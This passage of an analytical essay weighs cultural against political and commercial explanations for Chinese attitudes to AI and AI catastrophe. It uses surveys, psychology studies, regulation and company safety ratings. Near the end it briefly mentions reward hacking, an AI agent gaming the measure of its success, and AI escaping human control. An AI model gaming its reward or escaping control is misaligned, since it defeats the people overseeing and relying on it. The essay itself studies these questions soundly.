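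The Melbourne study gives a rough idea of how much of China's high trust in AI and acceptance of it is specific to China. Gillespie and colleagues found that 57% of people in emerging economies trusted AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones and 68% in China. China is therefore 29 points above the advanced average, while emerging economies as a group are 18 points above it. For acceptance of AI, China's 92% is 27 points above the advanced average, and the emerging average is 19 points above it. So China shares roughly two-thirds of its difference from the rich countries with countries such as India and Nigeria. A specifically Chinese cause, whether philosophical, political or something else, might explain the remaining 8 to 11 points. The calculation is crude, partly because China is itself in the emerging group and partly because online samples may overstate trust and acceptance across that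 whole group.

Confucian heritage also poorly explains trust in government, which Fung and Etienne partly attribute to it. When Ipsos asked people in 30 countries in 2025 whether they trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, 32% agreed in Japan, 46% in South Korea and 81% in Singapore. These three countries share a Confucian heritage, yet their results span almost the whole range, from the lowest figure of 31% in the United States to the highest in Singapore. The survey did not include China, but Edelman found that 86% of its Chinese respondents trusted their government to do what is right.

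Changes over time fit the heritage hypothesis no better. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of people who thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks rose by 9 points in China, 10 in France and 12 in Germany. In India, the share of people who said AI made them nervous rose by 14 points in one year. Attitudes that change this fast seem to depend a good deal on recent events, or else the polls are less precise than they appear.

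These comparisons can't settle the matter, because the table has only nine countries and they differ in many ways besides philosophy and income. China is a one-party state, Japan has an unusually old population, and Singapore is a single city. South Korean companies produce much of the memory that AI systems need, which might make Koreans excited about AI regardless of any Confucian influence. With so few cases, almost any pattern would fit several explanations. The countries also aren't independent of one another, since their people use many of the same products and hear the same claims from the companies that sell them.

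What polls can show about culture also depends on which countries and questions are chosen. Vietnam shares the Confucian heritage, but it is not among the 30 countries in Stanford's chart of trust in government. Writers disagree about how Confucian Singapore is. Japan looks pessimistic on some questions but not others. According to Stanford HAI, more than 60% of people in each of Japan, South Korea, Mexico and Nigeria expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminated, whereas 67% of Americans expected it to eliminate jobs.

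The test counts against the strong version, which predicts that Chinese and Japanese attitudes will be similar, because the polls do not show this. It provides little evidence against the weak version. Confucian heritage might raise enthusiasm by a few points in every country that shares it, and other differences between the countries could easily hide an effect of that size. Comparing people within one country avoids many of these difficulties, because they live under the same government and in the same economy.

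### Disagreement within China

National averages hide a good deal of anxiety among young Chinese people, especially about work. In September 2025 the Tencent Research Institute, which belongs to one of China's largest technology companies, surveyed more than 3,000 internet users. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* reports that the younger respondents were, the more anxious they felt about their occupations, and that nearly 80% of respondents worried that AI would devalue their professional skills. ChinaTalk relates this to education, on which Chinese households spend 17.1% of their annual income, more than households anywhere else. They do so mostly in the hope that their children will get good office jobs, which AI threatens just as the children are ready to apply for them.

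The party newspaper People's Daily reported in 2025 that 71.59% of young respondents were worried about "high-quality employment and the impact of AI technology". Only the cost of housing and living worried more of them. But the question combined two worries, so a graduate who could not find a job and had never thought about AI would presumably have agreed.

Wei, a former correspondent for the state broadcaster China Central Television, describes calmer attitudes. In the survey of more than 7,000 people, concern about AI taking jobs fell from 60.5% to 39.44% within a year. The most common worry, shared by 45.79%, was that people who rely too much on AI will lose their own abilities. A poll that offered only unemployment and catastrophe as options would have missed this worry, which has little to do with either.

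Wei's main claim is that young Americans feel more threatened by AI than young Chinese do. The article cites polls of young Americans, including a Harvard poll in which 59% of those aged 18 to 29 thought AI threatened their job prospects, but its Chinese figures seem to cover respondents of all ages. Since the Tencent survey found that younger people were more anxious, an average across all ages would make young Chinese look calmer than they are. The two countries' polls also used different questions. These figures therefore do not establish the claim, though it might be true.

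Job anxiety depends on the job as well as on age. ChinaTalk estimates, in what it calls a back-of-the-envelope calculation, that about 72% of Chinese workers and 47% of Americans have jobs that require them to be physically present, for instance in a factory or a restaurant kitchen. Chatbots threaten these jobs less immediately than desk jobs. This alone could make China look calmer. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of desk workers and 30% of everyone else in both countries were worried about AI. Then 46% of American workers would be worried but only 38% of Chinese workers, even though people in the same kind of job were equally likely to worry in both countries. An online poll that reached mostly office workers would hide part of this difference.

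State employees have their own reasons to be relaxed about AI. Some experts think that about 50 million people in China are on a government-funded payroll, and many of them are very unlikely to lose their jobs. One interviewee told ChinaTalk that ambitious civil servants seem particularly keen on AI because so much of their work consists of restating approved phrases in new documents. A former organiser for the Communist Youth League reported using the Chinese model DeepSeek for more than 80% of speeches and meeting summaries. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that an official and a newly qualified programmer could answer the same poll very differently, even if both had studied the same classics at school.

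Region may matter as well. The layoffs that Qian describes were concentrated in the industrial north-east, while the Pearl River Delta in the south grew rich. Qian thinks the fear of being left behind began in the north-east and has since spread through the whole country. If it is still stronger there, people in Shenyang should be more anxious about AI than people in Guangzhou. The Ipsos and Melbourne figures for China are national percentages, so they cannot show whether this is true, but a poll with results by province could. If it found a large difference, Confucianism would be an unlikely reason, because both cities inherited it.

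## Psychological studies comparing Chinese and Western participants

Psychologists can test the cultural explanation more directly than pollsters can, by asking the same people how they see their place in the world and what they think of AI, and checking whether one answer predicts the other. Several teams have found large differences between Chinese and Western participants, and these are probably the best evidence that culture affects attitudes to AI. But most of the questions were about chatbots, household assistants and traffic cameras, and very few were about catastrophe.

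### What people want from an AI

*How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, by Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), draws on a distinction in cultural psychology between independent and interdependent models of the self. People with an independent model see themselves as separate individuals who act on the world around them, while people with an interdependent model see themselves as connected to other people and their surroundings, and try to fit in with both. Psychologists have traced the interdependent model to philosophies that treat people as part of nature, so the theory partly resembles Bing Song's. The team reasoned that if Chinese people tend towards the interdependent model, they should care less about controlling AI and more about feeling connected to it.

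In a pilot study, the team showed people pictures in which arrows of different sizes ran between a person and the environment, and asked which picture came closest to the ideal. A score of 1 meant the environment strongly influenced the person, and 7 meant the person strongly influenced the environment. The 121 Chinese participants averaged 3.62, the 121 African Americans 4.20 and the 131 European Americans 4.47.

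The main study was an online survey of 348 other people. Each read about one imaginary AI, such as one that manages a home or protects wildlife, and rated how important it was to control it and to feel connected to it. They then chose one description of an ideal AI from each of nine pairs.

| | European Americans (127) | African Americans (105) | Chinese (116) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control (1 to 5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
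| Importance of connection (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| Prefer an AI with autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |
| Prefer an AI with feelings | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| Prefer an AI that sets the terms on which it deals with people | 20% | 20% | 52% |

Cultural group accounted for 33% of the variation in how active and lifelike people wanted AI to be and 17% in the wish for connection, but only 5% in the importance of control. Control is the measure closest to AI risk, and Ge and colleagues point out that the Chinese participants wanted it too; their average was well above the middle of the scale. About half of them preferred an AI that decides for itself how to deal with people, which may alarm anyone worried about catastrophe, but they were imagining a machine that helps with lessons or finds faults on an assembly line, not one that could overpower them.

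The African American results make it harder to attribute all such differences to national politics. African Americans live under the same government as European Americans and can buy the same products, yet they wanted significantly more connection with AI. Confucianism presumably does not explain this difference. The results also fit the theory poorly, because the two American groups had not differed significantly in the pictures they chose in the pilot.

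### From a difference to an explanation

A difference between two national samples does not show what caused it. Suppose that 34% of people in one country and 18% in another would like a chatbot as a friend, and a researcher suspects this is because more people in the first country believe machines have minds (60%, compared with 20% in the second). If half of the believers and a tenth of the non-believers in each country want the chatbot, the belief accounts for the whole gap, because people with the same belief are equally likely to want it in either country. But if 34% of both believers and non-believers want it in the first country, and 18% of both in the second, the belief explains none of the gap, even though it is three times as common in the first country.

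When a measured belief accounts for a difference in this way, psychologists call it a mediator. Finding one is better evidence than comparing averages, but it does not prove causation if the researcher measured everything at the same time. For example, people might come to see minds in chatbots because they enjoy them, rather than enjoy them because they see minds in them.

In a mediation analysis by Ge and colleagues, the importance people gave to control and to connection together accounted for a little under half of the gap between Chinese participants and European Americans in how active they wanted AI to be. But these ratings are themselves attitudes to AI, so the analysis uses two such attitudes to explain a third. The researchers measured the belief that was supposed to underlie all three, about people and their environment, only in the pilot, which had different participants. The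 study therefore cannot show whether the Chinese participants who held that belief most strongly were the ones who wanted connection with AI.

### Seeing minds in machines

Dunigan Folk, Chenxi Wu and Steven Heine measured both attitudes toward social chatbots and a proposed cause of those attitudes in the same people (*Cultural Variation in Attitudes Toward Social Chatbots*, abstract reprinted in Lewis 2025, *Cultural Beings*). The proposed cause was anthropomorphism, the tendency to attribute human qualities such as consciousness to things that aren't human. Shinto and Buddhism draw no sharp line between people and the rest of nature, and the researchers thought this might make even non-believers more likely to see a mind in a chatbot.

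Their first study compared 675 students of East Asian and European descent at one Canadian university. The East Asian students expected to enjoy a conversation with a chatbot more than the European students did, although both groups lived in Canada. The results gave little support to the proposed cause, however. The two groups did not differ significantly in animism, the attribution of life or spirit to natural things, and the general measure of anthropomorphism did not significantly account for the difference in expected enjoyment. One question from that measure, about whether robots are conscious, accounted for roughly a tenth of the difference, but the researchers picked out that question afterwards.

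The researchers registered their main predictions for the second study in advance and surveyed 314 people in China, 310 in Japan and 360 in the United States. Chinese participants expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot more than talking to a stranger, while Americans expected the opposite. Everyone also read a conversation that had left one person feeling emotionally connected to the other party, which was a chatbot in one version and a human in the other. Americans approved of the chatbot version less than the human one, by 0.60 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers are spread). Among Chinese participants the difference was 0.18, small enough to be due to chance. The researchers also predicted that the chatbot, relative to the human, would unnerve Americans more than Chinese participants, but they found no significant difference.

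This study used a new eight-question scale for anthropomorphism of technology. Chinese and Japanese participants scored higher on it than Americans, and the scores partly accounted for why they expected more enjoyment. Of these studies, it comes closest to showing that a belief explains a difference between Chinese and American attitudes to AI.

The Chinese participants also reported more exposure to advanced technology, and familiarity could make people like chatbots. But anthropomorphism still mattered when the researchers took exposure into account. They measured exposure with only one question, but the Japanese participants reported no more of it than the Americans and still scored higher on anthropomorphism.

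The link to religion is weaker because the researchers inferred it from history. Their clearest example of a religion that finds spirits in objects is Shinto, which is Japanese, yet the Chinese participants scored higher on anthropomorphism than the Japanese participants.

Folk, Wu and Heine called for experiments that change how human a machine seems and then measure people's attitudes. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports such research across ten countries. Humanlike design reliably made people see a chatbot as more human, but its effect on trust depended on culture, and a design that increased trust in one population could reduce it in another. Seeing a machine as more human therefore does not necessarily make people comfortable with it.

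### Seventy-one futures in Germany and China

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*, asked about catastrophe, but only in passing. They recruited 52 people from Germany and 60 from China through their own social networks. Each participant rated a random 15 of 71 statements about what AI might do within ten years. Participants rated how likely, risky and beneficial each development would be, and its overall value, on scales that the team converted to run from −100 to +100.

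On average, the Chinese participants gave these futures a value of 19.7, while the German participants gave them −11.9. The Chinese participants also saw less risk (3.5 against 18.4) and more benefit (21.5 against 7.1). The two groups did not differ significantly in how likely they thought the developments were. The table shows three of the statements closest to catastrophe.

| Within ten years, AI... | Likelihood: China | Likelihood: Germany | Risk: China | Risk: Germany | Value: China | Value: Germany |
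|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −19.0 | −54.2 | 14.3 | −20.8 | −4.8 | −37.5 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −37.0 | 0.0 | 6.7 | 70.4 | −3.7 | −66.7 |
| considers humans as a threat | −22.9 | −40.7 | 6.2 | 40.7 | 2.2 | −70.4 |

The Chinese participants rated loss of control as less likely and much less risky than the Germans did, but they rated the destruction of humanity as both likelier and riskier. Selective quotation could therefore make the Chinese participants look either calm or alarmed. Neither conclusion would be safe, because only about a dozen people in each country rated each statement. Some of the averages are also hard to believe. The Germans rated the destruction of humanity below the middle of the risk scale, even though the question asked how risky it would be if it happened. Brauner and colleagues advise caution about single statements and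 base their main conclusions on the averages across all 71.

Those averages don't show that the Chinese participants ignored risk. Across the 71 statements, perceived risk and benefit had about equal weight in how the Chinese participants valued a development, while for the Germans benefit had about twice the weight of risk. The two groups also did not differ significantly on a standard questionnaire about general attitudes to AI.

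Sindermann, Sha and colleagues developed another measure, a five-question scale in German, Chinese and English that scores acceptance of AI separately from fear of it. One of the three questions on fear concerns the destruction of humankind, but the fear score also covers job losses, so it does not measure fear of catastrophe alone. Brauner and colleagues report that Sindermann's team later found that a Chinese sample accepted AI more than a German one, but found no such difference in fear. People in China may well like AI more than Germans do without fearing it less.

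### What else differs between the samples

Nationality is a poor substitute for culture in these studies, because Chinese and Western participants also differ in income, government, news media and experience of AI. Ge and colleagues controlled for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI, and the main differences they found remained. They acknowledge other possible causes, including how much people expect AI to replace them at work. Brauner and colleagues call country of origin a "pragmatic proxy" for culture and suggest that trust in government may help explain Chinese participants' optimism, but they did not measure that trust.

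The samples are open to criticism. In the main study by Ge and colleagues, about a third of the Chinese recruits failed the attention checks, compared with about a tenth of the European Americans. In their second study, Folk, Wu and Heine excluded about a third of the Chinese recruits, but only a tenth of the Americans, for misreading who was talking to whom. Both teams answer this criticism well by showing that their main results held when they included these people. Brauner and colleagues argue that volunteers from their own networks answered more thoughtfully than paid strangers would have. That may be true, but the volunteers were mostly highly educated, so their answers do not show what other people think.

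Even large differences between Chinese and Western participants can be hard to interpret. In *AI Eyes on the Road* (2025), Chinese participants saw less risk than Europeans and Americans in two of three kinds of traffic surveillance, by 0.71 to 1.14 standard deviations. Chinese participants also rated the kind Europeans found most risky as riskier than the kind Europeans found least risky, but the gap was 0.29 standard deviations in China and 1.52 in Europe. Confucian respect for authority might explain the Chinese answers, but so might years of living with cameras or confidence in the officials who run them.

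Even if the cause is cultural, researchers must still decide which part of culture matters. *Whose Values Are AI Models Aligning With* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reviews several candidates, including the psychologist Geert Hofstede's idea of uncertainty avoidance, a preference for rules and stability. Japan and Germany score high on it, while China and the Nordic countries score low. This might explain why Chinese people seem more relaxed about AI than both Germans and Japanese people. Confucian heritage cannot explain the difference between China and Japan, because they share it. However, uncertainty avoidance would group China with Denmark rather than with its neighbours.

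Dong, Conway and colleagues (2026) report in *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application* that a psychological model can predict how fears of AI in different occupations vary between countries. If they are right, researchers may not need to treat nationality as a cause in itself. However, these fears are about AI taking on particular jobs, not about human extinction.

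### From chatbots to catastrophe

Whether someone would enjoy talking to a chatbot doesn't show how likely they think AI is to escape human control. People who see a mind in a machine might find it both better company and more dangerous, since it may have aims of its own. The philosopher Zhao Tingyang similarly says that the danger begins with machines that can reflect on themselves. Attitudes also depend on how AI is used. Liu and colleagues describe a Japanese survey in which people were more concerned about the ethics of AI in weapons than in other settings, so a preference about AI for wildlife conservation is a poor guide to fears about far more powerful AI.

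Psychologists can measure some of the traits that cultural writers appeal to. One is dialectical thinking, a readiness to accept contradiction and expect change, which scholars have long linked to Confucianism and Buddhism. *East Asian countries lead the world in embracing contradiction and change* (Setionago, 2026) describes an analysis that found it strongest in East Asia. The analysis covered 139 studies in 28 countries, according to UC Santa Barbara. Song gives openness to change as a likely reason for Chinese calm, so this is an obvious trait to test. But a person at ease with contradiction could both seriously fear AI and have high hopes for it, as many respondents to Zeng and Sun's survey apparently did. The analysis compared average scores between countries, so it cannot show whether the people who think most dialectically worry less about AI.

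None of these studies links a Chinese philosophical tradition to beliefs about AI catastrophe. Folk, Wu and Heine measured beliefs that may owe something to Buddhism, but they asked about chatbots. Brauner and colleagues asked about the end of humanity without measuring such beliefs. Together, the studies give some support to the weak version of the cultural explanation for attitudes to AI products. Chinese participants were more open to a personal connection with AI, seemingly in part because they more readily saw human qualities in technology.

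To extend that support to catastrophe, researchers would have to ask the same people whether humans are part of nature, whether they trust their government, whether machines will ever surpass people, and how likely a catastrophe is. The answers could show whether the beliefs that Song says explain Chinese calm predict less fear, and whether they do so among Americans too.

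## Political and commercial incentives as an alternative explanation

Critics who doubt that culture is the main cause usually point to incentives. They argue that people in China hear mostly good news about AI, have few independent organisations to warn them about it, and expect the state to deal with whatever goes wrong. Chinese developers, meanwhile, have much stronger reasons to catch up with their American rivals than to prepare for a catastrophe. Some of these causes are much better supported by evidence than others.

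Most explanations based on political and commercial incentives come from specialists in Chinese AI policy. Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer at the Carnegie Endowment, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding and the staff of Concordia AI all explain the actions of Chinese officials and companies by the pressures on them. They don't criticize cultural explanations, so critics who use their findings have to make the case against those explanations themselves.

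### State promotion

The Chinese government has promoted AI since its 2017 national plan, which linked the technology to "the great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation". An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, contrasts this language of national mission with American and European policy documents that start from the rights AI might infringe. People who first hear of AI as a national project may well think of it differently from people who first hear of it as a threat. But the article is about how quickly institutions adopt AI, and it offers no evidence on what the public fears. It also returns to culture at the end, citing a Beijing friend's idiom, *zhong zhi cheng cheng*, that supposedly has no clean English equivalent, though "unity is strength" is fairly close.

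In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, released *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), known as the AI+ plan. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025), the "penetration rate" of AI agents and new-generation intelligent terminals (devices such as phones with AI built in) should pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A New York Times article reprinted in the Indian newspaper DT Next described these figures as shares of "Chinese society", which makes the targets sound more like they apply to people than to devices, but someone can own such a phone without having decided that she likes AI.

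Local officials have career reasons to promote AI. According to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, regional leaders are judged on jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation and social stability. Guarding against a global catastrophe would do little to improve their results on any of these measures. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) call the early version of AI+ a "policy meme", a slogan that local governments could turn into their own projects. Liaoning Province, for example, said it would build an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027.

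The AI+ plan cannot have created the enthusiasm that pollsters found, because Ipsos collected its 2025 answers months before the State Council released the plan. About three-quarters of Chinese respondents apparently already thought in 2022 that AI products did more good than harm. Earlier promotion of AI might have contributed to this enthusiasm. Comparing provinces that began promoting AI early with those that began late would test this better than national figures do.

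Angela Li interviewed political and corporate actors for *The Fiction of "Socialist AI"*, which examines another account of how China differs. She concludes that companies use the idea of "socialist AI" to justify profit-driven expansion and insecure work, while the state uses it to consolidate its authority. Li's subject is socialism rather than Confucianism, but her work gives a reason to ask who benefits when officials or executives describe Chinese AI as different from AI elsewhere.

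### Bad news and the people who might spread it

Self-driving car crashes have attracted wide attention on the Chinese internet, but censors have removed posts about them, according to the article in DT Next. State media have also compared taxi drivers' fears for their jobs to those of the Luddites, the English workers who broke machines in the 1810s. Lingua Sinica's *AI for Human Propaganda* (2026) describes a March 2026 forum in Henan, co-organised by the internet regulator, where speakers praised AI as a way to produce "positive energy", the party's term for upbeat coverage. The article suggests that any Chinese journalists who worry about what AI will do to reporting do so privately.

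Censoring news of AI failures may make people trust AI products more, but it is less obvious how it would calm fears of extinction, which depend mostly on arguments about future machines. Those arguments have circulated in China for years, including in Zhao Tingyang's book and Huang Tiejun's articles. Even state media mentioned "loss of control" after a leadership study session in early 2026, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25* notes.

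Officials have also publicised some dangers. In 2026 the national computer emergency team warned about OpenClaw, the AI agent that thousands had queued to install, and the Ministry of State Security issued a guide to using it, the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual". Readers forwarded a People's Daily report on the warning more than 100,000 times on WeChat, and the manual received more than a million views on the social network RedNote, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. So Chinese readers take an interest in AI's dangers when the authorities raise them. Control of the media may have more effect on which dangers people think about than on how fearful they are in general.

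China also lacks organisations that could turn private worry into a public campaign. ChinaTalk explains that all legal unions, with roughly 300 million members on paper, belong to the state-run All-China Federation of Trade Unions. The federation has to support the party's policy of adopting AI while answering workers' fears about it, and company unions often behave more like personnel departments. When workers in Shenzhen tried to organise independently in 2018, the government cracked down and jailed some of them.

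Reactions to Seedance 2.0, a video generator from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, suggest that organisations can affect how forcefully concerns about AI are pressed. In the United States, film-makers said their jobs were at risk, and Disney and the Motion Picture Association, which represents the big studios, accused ByteDance of infringing copyright. In China, shares in short-video companies surged, and the director Jia Zhangke said he wasn't worried. But Feng Ji, who founded a leading Chinese game developer, wrote online that intellectual property law would face "unprecedented challenges". Feng shared some of Hollywood's concern but had no trade association to press it.

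This mechanism explains attitudes to job losses better than attitudes to catastrophic risk, because unions seldom campaign about extinction. For catastrophic risk, China's lack of pressure groups like MIRI is more relevant. China has organisations that study extreme risks, including Concordia AI and Zeng Yi's centre, but they mostly publish research and bring experts together.

### Trust that the state will step in

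Chinese parents who let their children use AI toys because they trust the government have some grounds for that trust. Regulations require companies to test models before release and to label AI-generated content. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, discusses both subjects in Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*. The final rules on AI companions ban virtual partners and virtual family members for minors, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

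These grounds are weaker for catastrophic risks. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), an issue of Ding's ChinAI newsletter, recommends an interview with the Chinese legal scholar Zhang Linghan. It explains that China's rules for frontier AI rely mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government" and do not require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. A parent who wrongly assumed that officials were checking for rogue AI as carefully as they check for obscenity would still be reassured.

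### What developers gain and lose

China's binding AI rules are mostly about content. Sheehan and Singer (2025) write in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that controlling politically sensitive material has been the core driver of these rules. The second AI Safety Governance Framework, which isn't binding, includes loss of control over AI as one of nearly thirty risks. Sheehan and Singer add that regulators audit how reliably chatbots give acceptable answers to politically sensitive questions. A company with few safety staff would sensibly assign most of them to work on those answers.

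The word "safety" can therefore mislead. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, worked with Ant Group to examine the reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 model writes before answering. They found sensitive categories in 6% of it and called this a "new type of content security risk", according to ChinAI. Another researcher could have examined the same text for signs of intent to deceive users. Similarly, TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) describes a department that mostly finds, generates and cleans data. Its head used to oversee platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok.

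At the Shanghai conference, Graylin and colleagues found that developers generally treated safety as a matter of compliance and gave little priority to loss of control. Chips were scarce, and practitioners estimated that Huawei's were about two generations behind the leading foreign ones. Developers therefore still trained their best models largely on foreign hardware, through partners abroad. Several people argued that a company short of computing power will test its models less thoroughly, and that the US government would supply more computing power if it really cared about safety.

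They had an obvious interest in saying so. More chips would make testing cheaper, but they wouldn't give a company a reason to do more of it. American developers have more chips, yet the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Some made their promises depend on what competitors do.

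Chinese companies are also racing to catch up. Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* (2026) reports that DeepSeek hopes to at least double the size of every department in pursuit of AGI, and that Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, plans to spend the proceeds of a share listing on the same goal. In *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab*, published by Into Asia, Zhang Chi, who worked at the laboratory from 2025 to 2026, talks about the shortcuts Chinese laboratories take and says he thinks the gap with the leading American ones is widening. An engineer who agrees with him could reasonably expect someone else to build the first uncontrollable model.

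Money is also tight. Graylin and colleagues report that, except in video generation, AI services earn little inside China and growth comes from foreign customers. Chinese people call ruinous price competition "involution". Ding recommends research on involution, but it covers property and electric cars, so its relevance to AI safety budgets is a plausible guess.

There is little direct evidence on safety funding. In February 2025 leading Chinese institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that the association had no dedicated staff and no budget of its own that autumn. But the association exists mainly to talk to foreigners, so its lack of a budget does not show how much companies spend on safety.

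Some of the neglect follows from a forecast that the danger is not near. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that AGI might escape control but ranked this danger as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to arise soon. Like the judgement that Kyle Chan attributes to Chinese companies, this is a technical opinion. It may be convenient for a company with money at stake, but the people who hold it may be sincere and may be right.

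### Promises and practice

On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and Zhipu, endorsed a set of safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance that works closely with CAICT. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that they promised, among other things, to fund safety teams, red-team their models, accept outside oversight and research the safety of agents and robots. CAICT asked the companies to report on their progress by 15 March but could not enforce the commitments. Three Chinese companies had already signed the international commitments made in Seoul in May 2024, which placed more emphasis on defining in advance which risks would be critical.

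Companies renewed the Chinese commitments in July 2025, adding slightly more about frontier risks, but DeepSeek was notably absent. AI Frontiers also reports that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, although compliance was patchy everywhere.

That same month the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a detailed Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, along with an analysis of the risks posed by various Chinese and foreign models. Chinese evaluators had previously done little on strategic deception or weapons of mass destruction. The laboratory used testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, remarked on how far its choice of risks and methods had converged with British and American practice. Shared heritage did not stop these researchers from taking extreme risks seriously, and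 their state-backed laboratory is under less pressure to sell chatbots than Alibaba or DeepSeek.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that the commercial developers Zhipu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek still had no published safety framework. CAICT tests these companies' models, and in July 2025 it rated two of 15 as high risk and nine as medium risk. But ChinAI notes that CAICT anonymises most of its results, so a company with a bad score suffers little embarrassment.

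Safety activity had increased by the autumn. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 model in September 2026. In October, it reported DeepSeek's work against reward hacking, in which an agent games the measure of its success, and new limits on using the Kimi model for cyberattacks. Concordia AI's own tests were less encouraging. In May, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated, and in August it found that its risk indices had risen severalfold.

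### Comparing developers

If national culture determined how careful a developer is, developers from the same country should be similarly careful. The Future of Life Institute asked seven experts, including Zeng Yi, to grade nine companies from 0 (F) to 4 (A), using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026.

| Developer | Country | Overall score | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
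| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US-owned, based in London | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | D- | F |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | China | 0.88 | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | C- | F |
| xAI | US | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | D- | F |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F |

The five American-owned developers average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74, a difference of about one point. Anthropic and xAI differ by two points, and a difference in national culture can't explain that gap because both are American. Two Chinese companies also scored higher than xAI. Since the previous edition, in the winter of 2025, xAI and DeepSeek have both fallen from a D to an F, which is too fast a change for inherited tradition to explain.

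No Chinese company scored above a D-, which a defender of the cultural explanation could still cite as evidence. Differences between companies in one country don't rule out a cultural cause for differences between countries. But the Chinese companies also share a regulator and a shortage of chips, so political and commercial incentives could explain their low scores just as well. Mistral, a French company with neither a Confucian heritage nor a Chinese regulator, came last, and the reviewers complained that its leaders consistently play down frontier risk.

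The grades for current harms favour the incentive account. Zhipu and Alibaba both scored higher in this category than in any other, and higher than Meta or xAI. Watermarking counts towards this grade, and Chinese law has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. The reviewers thought the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflected regulation rather than independent leadership on safety.

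The index covers only nine companies, and it partly measures openness. The five companies that answered the institute's questionnaire took the top five places. Reviewers also looked for things like a public whistleblowing policy, which a careful company might lack. DeepSeek's engineers could be more cautious than its F suggests, but outsiders have little way of knowing.

### If policy changes

Unlike the strong cultural version, the incentive account predicts that attitudes and practices will shift when the state changes its signals. Singer and Sheehan describe several such shifts in AI policy. The government regulated lightly from 2017 to early 2020, cracked down on technology companies until late 2022, and relaxed again after ChatGPT showed how far behind those companies were. Singer and Sheehan attribute these shifts to leaders tightening control when China looks technologically strong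 and the economy is growing, and loosening it when both look weak.

The pattern they describe concerns control of companies and information rather than fear of catastrophe. It became harder to test in 2025, when DeepSeek's success made China look strong while the economy remained weak. They say this combination made Beijing's next moves hard to predict.

Changes in official language in 2026 offer a better test. Xi Jinping warned about loss of control over AI in July, and the regulator warned of the same danger by September. If companies have merely been following incentives, they should now start to publish frameworks and test for loss of control. The measures at Zhipu and Kimi might be early signs, but both could have other causes, such as imitation of American companies. ByteDance's new department grew out of a data team that dates from 2023, so it isn't a clear response to Xi either.

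If people are calm because they trust the state, public opinion should change too. Someone who thinks officials have AI under control has reason to worry once they say it may escape, but the announcement gives no such reason to someone who is calm because she regards humans as one part of nature among others. Researchers could show an official warning to a random half of survey respondents and compare the two halves' fear of catastrophe. If the warning raised fear, someone who favours a cultural explanation might reply that official warnings are so effective in China because of Confucian respect for authority. Researchers would then have to run the same experiment in other countries to see whether the warning had less effect there.

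Seeing what AI can do, as well as policy signals, can change officials' minds about AI risk. According to ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, senior members of the Trump administration openly mocked AI safety, then began to take it more seriously after seeing what Anthropic's Mythos model could do. American culture had not changed in between. Chinese officials might react the same way to a comparable shock at home, regardless of classical Chinese thought or the party's earlier plans.

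### Silence, belief and conduct

Fear of punishment might explain why a Chinese engineer never mentions extinction from AI in public, but it would not change her private opinion, which is what cultural explanations try to account for. Promotion of AI and censorship can change private opinions, because they affect what people know. Someone who uses AI every day and has never read about its failures is likely to be sincerely optimistic.

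Competition explains people's conduct better than their beliefs do. An engineer can fear advanced AI and build it anyway because a rival would build it if he stopped, as Liu Shengyu's blog post illustrates. Many respondents to Zeng and Sun's survey also saw the danger and favoured going ahead. A theory that explained only their beliefs about the danger would not explain why they favoured going ahead.

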